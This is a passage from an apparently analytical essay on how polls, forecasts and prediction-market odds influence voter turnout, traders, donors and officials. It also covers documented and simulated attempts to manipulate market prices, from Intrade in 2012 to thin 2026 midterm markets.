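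Votes for Congress moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. Nieto's party, for example, gained 7.8 points, measured by its lowest share across three legislative contests. Voters may have wanted to support the same party in every contest, or they may have responded to the estimates Ipsos had also published for Congress. The two explanations are hard to separate.

### Does a close race bring people out?

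The French findings suggest that people vote less when the result is settled. Studies of whether people also vote less when they only expect a lopsided result have produced conflicting findings.

Swiss referendums provide some of the best evidence from real votes. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, studied 52 voting days in Geneva, where about 90% of voters post their ballots and officials record how many arrive each day. The last national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote. Turnout before that date was much the same whether the coming poll would be close or lopsided. Once the poll was out, turnout among people who had not yet voted was about 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days when the trailing side's share in the poll was 7.65 points (one standard deviation) higher.

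Campaigns also react to close polls, which could have produced the same pattern, but newspaper advertising increased only on the third day, too late to explain the first ballots. The evidence that close polls raised total turnout, rather than just making people vote sooner, is weaker and significant only at the 10% level.

Elsewhere in Switzerland, close polls had more effect on turnout where local newspapers covered them more. This held even for coverage in papers that sell mainly in another canton, whose editors were presumably not responding to local interest. In places whose politics differed from the country's, turnout began to follow the closeness of the national race only after national polls started in 1998. Before then, voters there presumably could not judge the national race well from their neighbours' views.

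Close Swiss polls seem to have helped the trailing side. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated each municipality's support for that side from past party votes. Where that support was 20 percentage points higher, turnout was about a quarter of a point higher after a poll of average closeness, and half a point higher after one that was a standard deviation closer. They calculate that three referendums, including two on immigration, would have gone the other way if the polls had shown an average lead of 61% to 39%. This calculation is less reliable than the Geneva result because it relies on differences between municipalities rather than on the exact day a poll came out.

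Experiments that give information to individuals have had less consistent results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed some people polls that indicated a close race and others polls that did not. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governor also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout. But in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) telephoned people in seven states and described a type of contest as decided by either fewer or more votes. The message about fewer votes raised turnout, and did so more than a standard reminder to vote.

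The content of the messages may explain part of the disagreement. Biggers and colleagues point out that information about a particular race can change people's beliefs about its candidates or importance as well as its closeness. They avoided this by describing a whole class of contests, and they kept the rest of the message the same.

Another possibility is that the two groups in the experiments that found no effect ended up with similar beliefs. Bursztyn and colleagues note that an experimenter can't stop people from following the news. By Election Day, both groups may therefore have thought the race equally close. Gerber and colleagues also caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much their polls changed beliefs.

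Earlier studies that Bursztyn and colleagues cite found that turnout is 1 to 2 points higher when a race is 10 points closer. By a rough calculation, an experiment that creates a lasting 10-point difference in beliefs needs about 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point effect, assuming turnout is around 60%. If only 2 points of the difference last until Election Day, the expected effect is 0.3 points, and the experiment needs about 420,000 people in each group.

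*A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-analyses 240 American experiments with letters, visits, calls and texts, and finds that their effects on turnout were 33% to 76% smaller in midterm and presidential elections, where voters already hear a great deal. Unlike a private message to one voter, a published poll reaches friends, families and newspapers at the same time, so people may discuss it and urge each other to vote.

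The studies support a modest effect of closeness on turnout, which is larger when the news is public and people believe it. The results differ on who benefits. The trailing side benefited in Switzerland, while the tentative French estimate favours the leader. This may be because a close poll gives the trailing side's supporters hope, while a final result takes it away.

These voters saw vote shares, near-final results or messages about past margins rather than win probabilities, and the difference could matter a great deal. Market odds can make a race that is close in the polls look lopsided. If people respond to how close a race looks, the odds might discourage them from voting even when the poll might encourage it. In a race like Peru's, seeing the odds of reaching the run-off would also save voters from having to work out who was viable, which might make strategic switching easier. The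 studies of real votes give good reason to expect such effects, but their results can't be used to calculate how large the effects would be.

### Restrictions on polls and early results

From April 6 until the election, Peru banned domestic media from publishing polls of voting intentions. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, Italy bans polls for the last 15 days before an election and Switzerland for the last 10, while Australia and the United States have no such rule. Until 2002, France banned them for the week before a vote. It now bans them only on the day of the vote and the day before.

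Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries, published in 2003, in which 59 allowed exit polls and 41 of those prohibited publishing them until voting had ended. In Germany, the fine for publishing early can reach 50,000 euros.

The case for withholding early results is fairly strong. Early results reach only people who vote late, and in France they seem to have kept many of those people at home. If late voters differ from early ones in income or politics, their lower turnout also changes whose views count. Peru's poll ban was meant to limit the influence of polls on voters, but it did not prevent this problem. When the electoral authority extended voting, exit polls had been public for hours and official results kept coming out. The authority urged people not to spread polls and quick counts, which were already easy to find.

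Banning polls before an election is harder to justify on this evidence. Everyone who votes on the day has access to the same polls, and in Switzerland close polls raised turnout. Under a ban, voters rely on older polls or on their neighbours, so the result isn't neutral. They may also be unable to vote strategically. In southern Lima, about 14% of registered electors at the matched places chose minor candidates on Sunday, after a week without new polls, compared with about 4% on Monday. Many of Sunday's voters might have chosen differently if they had known how the race stood.

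The counter-argument is that late polls can mislead, and a voter who abandons a favourite because of an inaccurate poll has no time to learn that it was wrong. Peru's two exit polls differed on second place, and neither gave voters a sound reason to think Nieto would finish second.

Having some people vote earlier, as France did, keeps results from them without restricting the press, but early voters miss late news. Morton and colleagues describe a study of California's 2008 presidential primary in which Meredith and Malhotra found that candidates who had withdrawn before election day got a significantly larger share of the vote in precincts where everyone had to vote by post than in precincts where people could wait.

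Every rule of this kind is hard to enforce. The French ban applied to French broadcasters, and in 2007 so many people looked for exit polls on Belgian and Swiss newspaper sites that several of the sites crashed. The price on an offshore prediction market would be at least as hard for governments to hide, because it changes by the minute and anyone can copy it into a message.

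## Traders, donors and officials who act on published odds

Most voters can change only one vote, but traders, donors and senior officials can have far more influence. A forecast that misleads a few of them may therefore matter more than one that misleads thousands of voters. On the night of the November 2018 US midterm elections, a faulty forecast may have moved both a prediction market and the government bond market.

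### Election night 2018

Howe (2018), in *Nate Silver Calls Timeout on Election Forecast as 538 Model Moves Drastically*, reported that FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Democrats an 87.5% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Traders' prices on PredictIt, a small American exchange, implied only a 68% chance the day before the election, according to Elections Etc's *forecasts for the us midterm elections 2018* (2018).

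FiveThirtyEight also ran a live model that updated as votes came in, and at about 8:15 p.m. Eastern time it gave the Republicans about a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues describe how, during the same period, PredictIt's price for a Republican House passed 50% and US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) before falling back. The Democrats won comfortably. By late November, Decision Desk HQ's *2018 Midterm Forecasting model analysis* (2018) had them on course to win 235 seats, with 218 needed for a majority.

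The model went wrong because of the order in which districts reported. Nathaniel Rakich of FiveThirtyEight, quoted in The Western Journal's *Newest Poll Model Triples Chances of GOP Keeping House* (2018), explained that many likely Republican districts, particularly in Florida, had become certain Republican wins before Democrats could secure many equivalent districts. If ten districts each have a 90% chance of going Republican, the expected number of Republican wins is nine, so winning all ten suggests that the party is doing better than forecast. A model that also assumes polls miss in the same direction everywhere will then raise the Republicans' chances in districts that haven't reported. That assumption had helped FiveThirtyEight in 2016. On election night in 2018, Silver said that the live forecast was too aggressive, and that he would make it wait for projected winners instead of using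 partial counts.

Westwood and colleagues see the episode as a sign that forecasts still influenced markets after 2016. Financial experts told reporters that the rise in yields was unlikely to be noise, because little else was happening in the United States and it was 1 a.m. in Britain. A rise also made sense because investors expected a Republican House to increase spending and cut taxes, which would raise inflation. Once the Democrats' victory was clear, longer-term bonds rallied because traders expected less stimulus from a divided Congress, according to BloombergQuint's *bonds not stocks may be the real midterm winners*.

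However, bond traders could have been reacting to the votes themselves. They did so in 2016, when yields plunged as the race proved closer than expected and rebounded once Trump's victory was clear, according to Liberty Street Economics' *U.S. Treasury Market Action on Election Night 2016* (2018). US government bonds trade for 22 to 23 hours a day, and 8:15 p.m. in New York is mid-morning in Tokyo, so many traders were awake. Some early news in 2018 was also bad for Democrats. Decision Desk HQ attributes the doubt about the House to early Senate results as well as to sensitive live forecasts.

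The published timings don't show whether traders were responding to the live forecast. The Block's *Results* (2018) compared FiveThirtyEight hourly on election day with PredictIt and Augur, a small cryptocurrency-based market. Both markets were flat until 6 p.m. and then seemed to follow FiveThirtyEight. But the first polling places also began to close at 6 p.m., so traders started to get real results at the same time as the live forecast did. Hourly snapshots can't show whether the forecast or the markets moved first within the hour. Minute-by-minute records would be more useful, because any rise in yields that came before the model's jump can't have been a response to it.

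When the model raised the Republicans' chances from 12.5% to 60%, their odds rose from 1:7 to 3:2, a factor of 10.5. If PredictIt's traders had started at 32% and treated this as completely reliable news, they would have multiplied their own odds by the same factor and reached 83%. A price only a little above 50% would mean that they discounted the model heavily or judged the results for themselves.

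The best evidence that the model influenced PredictIt is that the model mistakenly reacted to safe Republican districts going Republican, which gave people who looked only at the counts little reason to be surprised. PredictIt traders probably copied at least part of the model's move, although disappointing Senate results could explain some of the change in their prices. The evidence for an effect on bonds is weaker, because bond traders had their own sources and had long traded on election results.

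PredictIt's rules may have made the error harder to correct. The exchange capped each trader's stake in a contract at $850 (Crane and Strumpf, 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). At a price of 50 cents, a trader who spotted the mistake could buy at most 1,700 contracts on the Democrats, so pushing the price back would have taken many such traders.

### When agreement is not confirmation

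Herding makes it hard to tell how much evidence lies behind a set of forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters each say which of two equally likely candidates will win, and each has private evidence that points to the winner 70% of the time. If they work independently and all name candidate A, the odds in A's favour are

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

If nine of the ten forecasters copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence, and A's chance is 70%. The audience sees ten matching forecasts whether the forecasters copied or worked independently.

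Copying can be sensible for each forecaster and still leave the audience badly informed. Suppose the ten publish one after another, and the first two follow their own evidence and name A. The third should name A even if their own evidence favours B, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same reasoning applies to every later forecaster, so all ten name A based on two pieces of evidence, which justify a probability of only 84%.

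Partial copying also reduces the value of extra forecasts. If n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth between three and four. The formula doesn't depend on why the errors are related, so it applies equally to forecasters who use the same polls and to AI models that make the same mistakes.

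In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, people saw the average of their group's answers, all the individual answers, or nothing. The estimates of those who saw other answers moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The true answer often ended up near the edge of the group's range, where an outside observer would be less likely to look for it. People also became more confident.

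Agreement can grow faster than accuracy. For example, four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and after each round everyone moves halfway towards the group's average.

| Round | Estimates | Group average | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 90, 110, 170 | 110 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 90, 100, 110, 140 | 110 | 450 |
| 3 | 100, 105, 110, 125 | 110 | 188 |
| 4 | 105, 107.5, 110, 117.5 | 110 | 122 |

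The average stays 10 too high throughout. By the fourth round, the true value lies outside the range of answers, although the group looks far more certain than it did at the start. The individuals do improve, because

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group average + variance of the estimates

and copying reduces the variance.

This helps reconcile Lorenz's result with studies in which sharing information improved people's accuracy. In one game in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed a proportion, saw the others' guesses and guessed again. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar improvements whether people saw all the other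 answers or only an average. Individuals can gain in this way even if the group as a whole has learned nothing.

The group can learn too, if the people who know most change their answers least. In the table, if the person who said 90 had good reason to hold firm while the others moved towards her, the average would have fallen towards 100. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier research in which selecting the predictions of people who resist social influence improved collective accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends both on how centralised it is and on how people's first estimates are distributed. A famous forecast is about as centralised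 as influence can be, so copying it spreads both its information and its mistakes.

These experiments don't apply directly to market prices. Crane and Strumpf stress that a price is not an average of traders' opinions, because people who trade more influence it more. Kalshi gave them records of its 2024 election markets, in which traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. The politics of these traders' home areas did not predict which side they bet on. A model that all the heavy traders rely on is therefore more of a danger than a television forecast that thousands of small traders copy.

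### Campaign donors

Some donors don't want to waste money on a candidate who can't win. Others give when their preferred candidate is struggling, because money seems less necessary when the campaign is going well. Mutz (1995), in *Effects of Horse-Race Coverage on Campaign Coffers*, looked for both patterns in the 1988 contest for the Democratic presidential nomination.

Mutz counted the donations of $200 or more that four candidates received each week from July 1987 until the contest ended or they dropped out. To measure how well each campaign seemed to be doing, Mutz used a computer to classify a random sample of Associated Press stories as showing the candidate gaining or losing ground. Mutz then compared donations with the ratio of gaining-ground to losing-ground stories two to five weeks earlier, to allow for the time needed to request, post and record a cheque. Mutz also adjusted for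 the candidate's poll support and primary results, the amount of coverage, the money already raised and overall changes in donations to all candidates.

| Candidate | Change in weekly donations when good stories outnumbered bad by 2 to 1, compared with an even balance |
|---|---|
| Dukakis | about 120 more |
| Gephardt | about 100 more |
| Gore | about 30 fewer |
| Jackson | about 20 fewer |

The Dukakis estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern broadly fits what Mutz expected from the candidates' supporters. In a poll, 71% of Jackson's supporters said they backed him strongly, compared with 20% of Dukakis's, so bad news was more likely to make Jackson's supporters rally and Dukakis's hesitate. Gore fits the pattern less well, since only 34% of his supporters backed him strongly.

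Mutz's evidence is better than simply comparing popular and unpopular candidates, because it follows the same campaigns from week to week. The results also held when she removed stories about polls or fundraising. But something else, such as a policy announcement, could have brought in both good coverage and donations. The data also leave out small donors, who may have been especially important to Jackson. *Coverage and Campaign Coffers in 2012* (2018) found largely the same pattern in the 2012 Republican contest.

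Feigenbaum and Shelton (2012), in *The Vicious Cycle*, compared daily donations with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. These prices are closer to published probabilities than news coverage is. The study covered 26 candidates in six nomination contests between 1996 and 2008. A 1% rise in a candidate's price was associated with about 0.36% more in donations. Feigenbaum and Shelton describe this as 36% more money for a candidate whose price doubles, but on their logarithmic scale a doubling corresponds to about 28% more, or 37% once the carry-over from one day's donations to the next has built up.

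Donations could also raise a candidate's price, which would make it hard to tell which affects which. Feigenbaum and Shelton argue that this takes more than a week, because a campaign has to record the donation, decide how to use it and buy advertising before anyone responds. Any short-run relationship should therefore mainly reflect the effect of a candidate's prospects on donations. They use the exchange price as a summary of voter approval, endorsements and media attention, any of which donors could have noticed without seeing the odds. They do not claim that donors were watching the exchange.

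The study also found that spending raised a candidate's price, so success brought in money, which brought more success. In simulations, this loop was too weak on its own to keep one of two equally good candidates ahead after a lucky start.

### Comey's letter

A forecast can also influence an official who neither bets nor donates. On October 28, 2016, eleven days before the presidential election, the FBI's director, James Comey, wrote to Congress that the bureau had found emails that might be relevant to the investigation of Clinton's private email server it had finished in July. On November 6 he wrote again to say that the new emails had not changed the bureau's conclusion.

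In his 2018 memoir, *A Higher Loyalty*, Comey wrote that he had assumed from media polling that Clinton would win. He worried that if the FBI kept quiet, the public would see her as an illegitimate president once the truth came out. He thought this concern might have influenced him more than it would have in a closer race, but said he didn't know.

If the expectation that Clinton would win influenced Comey's decision to send the letter, that expectation may have made her victory less likely. The forecast would then have been self-defeating through its effect on one reader. No forecaster could have allowed for this, because it depended on an unexpected discovery and one man's judgement.

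Comey's account is weak evidence that win probabilities in particular influenced him. He was explaining a heavily criticised decision more than a year later, and people are often poor judges of their own motives. He also referred to polls, which showed Clinton ahead, so he might have written the same letter if no one had published win probabilities.

### Biden's withdrawal

In the summer of 2024, Democratic politicians had to decide whether to press President Joe Biden to leave the race. Before his debate with Trump on June 27, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw were about 19%. They rose to 33% during the debate and about 50% the next day, and by early July traders had bet nearly $80 million on related contracts, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Nechepurenko. Biden withdrew on July 21.

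Nechepurenko argues that odds like these can help political elites coordinate. Many officials may privately want a candidate to go, while each fears being the first to say so. Suppose an official gains 1 unit if she speaks out and enough colleagues follow, and loses 4 if they don't. If p is the chance that they will follow, she should speak only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

which requires p to be above 80%. Private doubts, however widespread, don't help her much if she can't see them. A public price tells her that many people expect a withdrawal, and she knows that her colleagues can see it too. If it raises her estimate of p from 70% to 85%, she speaks, and her statement may persuade others.

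The argument is coherent, but nobody has measured the effect. Tens of millions of people watched the debate, so officials already knew that their colleagues had seen Biden struggle. The press also carried polls and calls for him to step aside. If traders and politicians were both reacting to the same events, we would expect the odds and the pressure from Democrats to rise together. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused the panic in the party, and accepts that research on the effects of public forecasts is mixed.

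Trading records show why officials would have been unwise to act on the first price they saw. *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) tracks Polymarket's presidential-winner contracts through three events that summer. The table shows how far the price of a Trump victory moved from its level before each event.

| Event | Largest move | After four hours |
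|---|---|---|
| Biden-Trump debate | up 11 cents | up 2 cents |
| Attempt on Trump's life | up 11 cents | still up about 11 cents |
| Biden's withdrawal | down 4 cents | down 2 cents |

A news programme that quoted the peak after the debate would have reported a change more than five times as large as the one still visible four hours later. Part of the spike probably came from traders managing their own risk, since those who stood to lose money if Trump won were especially likely to trade after the debate and to switch sides. The market was also thinner then than it later became. In a companion paper, Tsang and Yang (2026) found that the effect of a given amount of buying or selling on the price fell by more than a factor of ten over the market's ten months.

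Biden's withdrawal moved the price little, despite very heavy trading. One reason is that traders had expected it, and the price of a victory for his replacement, Kamala Harris, had begun to rise well before July 21. They also disagreed about whether it helped Trump. Tsang and Yang measured how evenly buying (B) and selling (S) were matched with

1 − |B − S| / (B + S)

The result is 0.2 if traders buy $90 worth and sell $10 worth, and 1 if they buy and sell equal amounts. The withdrawal had the most evenly matched trading of the three events. Viewers who see only the percentage can therefore miss a strong disagreement when the price stays steady on the day of a major event.

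Nechepurenko tries to predict which price moves will influence elites by multiplying ratings of how long a move lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how many traders are behind it. The debate scores about 0.15, the attempt on Trump's life 0.68 and Biden's withdrawal 0.22. The debate's low score is hard to reconcile with the campaign to replace Biden that it set off. The index may be using the wrong price, because it uses Trump's chances, while an official wondering about Biden's future would have looked at the odds of Biden withdrawing.

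The scores are also rough. Nechepurenko had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was, and judged how one-sided it was from the patterns that Tsang and Yang described. The withdrawal's persistence rating is about 1, the value for a price that tends neither to reverse nor to keep going. Tsang and Yang found a value of at most 0.49 in the first hour, which means frequent reversals. Using their figure would cut the withdrawal's score from 0.22 to about 0.11, below the debate's score. To find out whether the odds influenced Democratic leaders, researchers would need evidence of when each leader decided and what they had seen by then, such as dated messages that mention the market.

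## Attempts to manipulate the displayed odds, from Intrade to the 2026 midterms

If donors, officials and voters respond to published odds, someone who wants to influence them may try to move the odds by buying contracts. A manipulator deliberately pays more for a contract than it is worth, which would be a mistake for an ordinary trader, and accepts the loss in order to get a headline.

A manipulator's expected loss is much smaller than the sum he stakes. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning and her contracts trade at 50 cents. A supporter who buys until the price reaches 55 cents pays about 52.5 cents per contract on average, so a $1,000 purchase has an expected loss of about $48. Holding the price there costs more, because traders who know the true chance will keep selling to him, and he loses about $91 on average on each further $1,000 he spends.

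The cost of manipulating the odds depends on how much money other traders will bet against the manipulator. Raising a price by 5 cents costs the same whether the odds appear on an obscure website or on national television, but it is worth more to the manipulator on television. A bigger audience can also attract more traders, which makes the price harder to move. In 2026, however, the audience grew while election trading fell well below its 2024 level.

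People with a stake in what observers believe try to move prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues set up laboratory markets in which outsiders had to forecast an asset's value from its price. When some traders were given a reason to care about those forecasts, they tried to distort the price.

### The Romney trader on Intrade

The best-documented suspected manipulator in a real election is an anonymous trader on Intrade, an online exchange that stopped trading in 2013. Intrade took more than $230 million in bets on the 2012 US presidential election, more than any other exchange. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in that market and found that one account, which they call Trader B, bet only on the Republican, Mitt Romney, or against Barack Obama.

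Trader B traded about 2.06 million contracts and lost $6.9 million, by far the largest loss in the market. The account supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the campaign, and a third in the last two weeks.

Most of that loss was the ordinary risk of backing an underdog. Trader B paid about 33 cents for each dollar of possible payout and would have received roughly $20 million if Romney had won. But Romney was cheaper on Betfair, a larger exchange, where Obama's price was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than on Intrade for the last few months of the campaign. If Betfair's prices were right and the gap applied to all of Trader B's purchases, the trader overpaid by $1 million to $2 million. By comparison, candidates, parties and outside groups spent over $2.6 billion on the presidential race.

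The gap between the exchanges doesn't prove that Trader B was distorting Intrade's price. Anyone who wanted to profit from the gap needed deposits on both exchanges, had to deal in pounds as well as dollars, and might have had to pay Betfair 2% to 5% of any winnings. Those obstacles alone could have allowed a gap to persist.

Election Day provides much better evidence. By mid-afternoon, Intrade's open orders included offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of their face value and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Nobody could push Obama's price higher without first buying all the Obama contracts on offer. As results came in, his price rose on Betfair but stayed near 70% on Intrade. Trader B spent more than $375,000 between 7:30 and 9 p.m. Eastern time to hold the Intrade price there, and traders who thought Obama contracts were underpriced could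 not send the exchange more money at short notice.

At about 9 p.m. Trader B withdrew, and Obama's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level. About an hour later the trader returned with lower bids for Romney, and the gap reopened. This sequence is hard to explain unless Trader B's orders were holding Obama's price down.

The motive is much less certain. Rothschild and Sethi consider three possibilities:

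- **Trader B thought Romney would win.** This is possible, but a believer should have preferred Betfair's lower price. An American might have found Betfair too difficult to use.
- **The bets offset a risk elsewhere.** In 2004, share prices had risen with the Republican's chances, so an investor betting on a fall in shares could have used a Republican contract as insurance. In 2012 that link seems to have disappeared. When Obama's price fell from 71% to 65% around his poor first debate, share prices fell slightly too.
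- **Trader B wanted Romney to look competitive.** Better odds might have helped with fundraising, morale or turnout. The 9 p.m. withdrawal fits this explanation, because voting had just ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls.

Rothschild and Sethi find the political motive the most plausible. The trader's return at 10 p.m. fits that motive less well, since no swing-state voters were left to encourage. Trader B may have been a stubborn Romney supporter who thought everyone else was wrong.

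Rothschild and Sethi also doubt that the trades achieved any political aim. Observers had noticed the odd orders that afternoon and could compare Intrade's prices with Betfair's. Television viewers in 2026 are less likely to see such a comparison. CNN, for example, has agreed to show only Kalshi's data.

### A large bet on Trump in 2024

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the presidential election, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. The bets paid off when Trump won.

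Large bets aren't necessarily manipulation. A trader who has paid for a private poll may know something the rest of the market doesn't, and the price should then rise. Viewers see the same increase whether the buyer has good evidence or is only trying to generate headlines. Trump's win in 2024 doesn't show whether the large bets on him were based on good evidence, because Polymarket's prices already made him the slight favourite.

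How someone trades may be a better clue. A trader with private information wants to buy cheaply, and so has reason to place small orders and avoid attention. Trader B left very large orders in full view while election news was arriving, when better-informed traders were most likely to take advantage of them.

### How manipulators could make prices more accurate

Some economists welcome manipulators because their losses reward other traders for finding out the truth. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to a standard market model a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target. Other traders can become better informed and bet on what they learn. They can profit from the manipulator because he trades for reasons unrelated to what the contract is worth. The more he is likely to lose, the more they stand to gain by becoming informed.

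In the model, the other traders don't know the manipulator's exact target. If they expect him to push the price up by 5 points on average, they allow for 5 points, and the average push has no effect. They can't allow for the uncertainty around that average, since the push might be zero or 10 points. That uncertainty adds errors to the price, but it also increases the profits traders can make from being informed. Hanson and Oprea show that the price can become more accurate overall as the uncertainty grows.

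Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* adds that nearly anyone must be able to trade with real money, and that people must know that powerful interests want to manipulate the price. Intrade only partly met these conditions, because traders couldn't add money on election night. PredictIt, which limited each stake to $850, would have met them even less.

Becoming informed also has to be worth the cost. If a private poll costs $20,000, nobody will commission one to correct a market in which traders have bet only $10,000. Hanson and Oprea's result also concerns average accuracy. A price that is wrong for only an hour can still mislead viewers if a news programme quotes it during that hour.

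Laboratory evidence on how well markets resist manipulation is mixed. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter found in 2006 that small experimental markets can resist it, and Hanson cites the study in his blog post as support for the theory. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), which Porter wrote with Deck and Lin, presented laboratory evidence against that conclusion.

Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information in the prices. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

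### How long a false price lasts

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) tested whether misleading bets at racetracks changed how other people bet. Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses, $500 at a time at a large track and $1,000 at a smaller one, then cancelled them before the race and compared those horses with others that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

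Markets about politics and world events may correct themselves far more slowly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, where users traded a play currency that they could convert into charity donations at 100 units to the dollar. In each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. They then measured the average gap between the raised and lowered prices.

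| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the original gap remained after two months, although the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move.

The experiments' designs partly explain why the results differed from those at the racetrack. Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, which removed their direct effect on the odds, so his experiment mainly tested whether other people would follow them. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place, and other traders had to spend money to reverse the effect. Horse races are also over within minutes, and regular bettors may agree fairly closely on what the odds should be.

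Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow correction with a model in which traders treat the price as evidence:

new belief = λ × market price + (1 − λ) × old belief

Here λ is the weight a trader gives to the price. Suppose she thinks an event has a 50% chance, a manipulator has raised the price to 55%, and λ is 0.4. Her new estimate is 52%, so she will still bet against the manipulator but has no reason to push the price below 52%. If λ is 1 for every trader, nobody corrects the price.

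The results broadly fit this account. Markets with more traders than the median recovered 33% of the shock within a week, compared with 17% for those with fewer, though even the busiest quarter of markets, with 56 traders on average, recovered only 37%. Where Metaculus, another forecasting site, published its own probability for the same question, the recovery was 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere, but this difference could be due to chance. If outside estimates help, a Senate race with many polls should be harder to distort than a House primary with none.

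Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices in 110 Manifold markets by 4 points, using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The average bet cost $15.72. Prices moved part of the way back, but those that had been raised were still higher on average on every day the researchers recorded. The markets were small, and the results may not apply to a presidential election with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

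For such markets, the best available evidence is a simulation. Smart and colleagues modelled 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader, or "whale", who always valued the contract at 10 points more than it was initially worth. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their equations give a simple rule for where the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's overvaluation

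A whale with 40% of the money who overvalues a contract by 10 points distorts the price by 4 points. Even a small share of the money can distort the price if the overvaluation is large enough. A whale with 10% of the money who bet as if an even race were already won would distort it by 5 points.

Moderate herding by the other traders made little difference in the simulation. When they relied heavily on the market price, the price recovered more slowly and sometimes swung back and forth. Well-informed traders made money from the whale, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts. However, the simulation probably makes markets look too robust, because each simulated trader receives an independent signal of the truth, while real traders read many of the same polls.

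### Thin markets in the 2026 midterms

Many markets on the midterms were cheap to manipulate. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) examined 7,466 markets on races for Congress, with data up to August 10. In 87% of them, traders had bet less than $10,000 in total. A $100 bet would have moved the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of the small markets that had open orders.

ACDC also found that 1% of Polymarket's wallets, about 400 accounts, made up 68% of its trading volume on these races, and that ten wallets made up 17%. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because the largest accounts may bet on opposite sides or trade in both directions, whereas the whale in Smart and colleagues' model always pushes the same way. The share of the top 1% had also fallen from 83% in 2024. Since one person can own several wallets, though, control could be more concentrated than these figures show. ACDC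 couldn't do the same calculation for Kalshi, which had far more trading, because Kalshi doesn't publish account data.

Kalshi, by contrast, says that when a trader put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate, in a market on the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the odds moved for only nine seconds. The figure comes from Kalshi's own study, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, and Kalshi has a commercial interest in showing that its prices are hard to distort.

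Kalshi and ACDC could both be right, because they describe different kinds of market. The bet on Pratt was more than a hundred times the total trading in any of ACDC's small markets. A big-city race with a well-known candidate attracts traders who will take the other side of a bet within seconds, but most congressional races don't. By August, 50 of the 470 seats accounted for 95% of Kalshi's congressional volume, and the other 420 averaged at most about $11,000 each.

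The nine-second figure is also of little use for judging a manipulator who keeps spending, as Trader B did for 90 minutes. However, ACDC collected its data almost three months before the election. At the same point in 2024, traders had placed only 8% of their eventual bets, so many prices probably became harder to move as the election approached.

Broadcasters could make manipulation more expensive by showing an average price instead of the latest one. If a manipulator raises the price by 10 cents for nine seconds, the 24-hour average rises by about a thousandth of a cent. Holding the price there for 90 minutes raises the average by only 0.6 cents. However, a daily average also responds slowly to real news. Averaging across exchanges would help too. Rothschild and Sethi report that in 2012 such averages were especially accurate once forecasters had corrected for the usual overpricing of underdogs.

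### Fake polls and candidates' own bets

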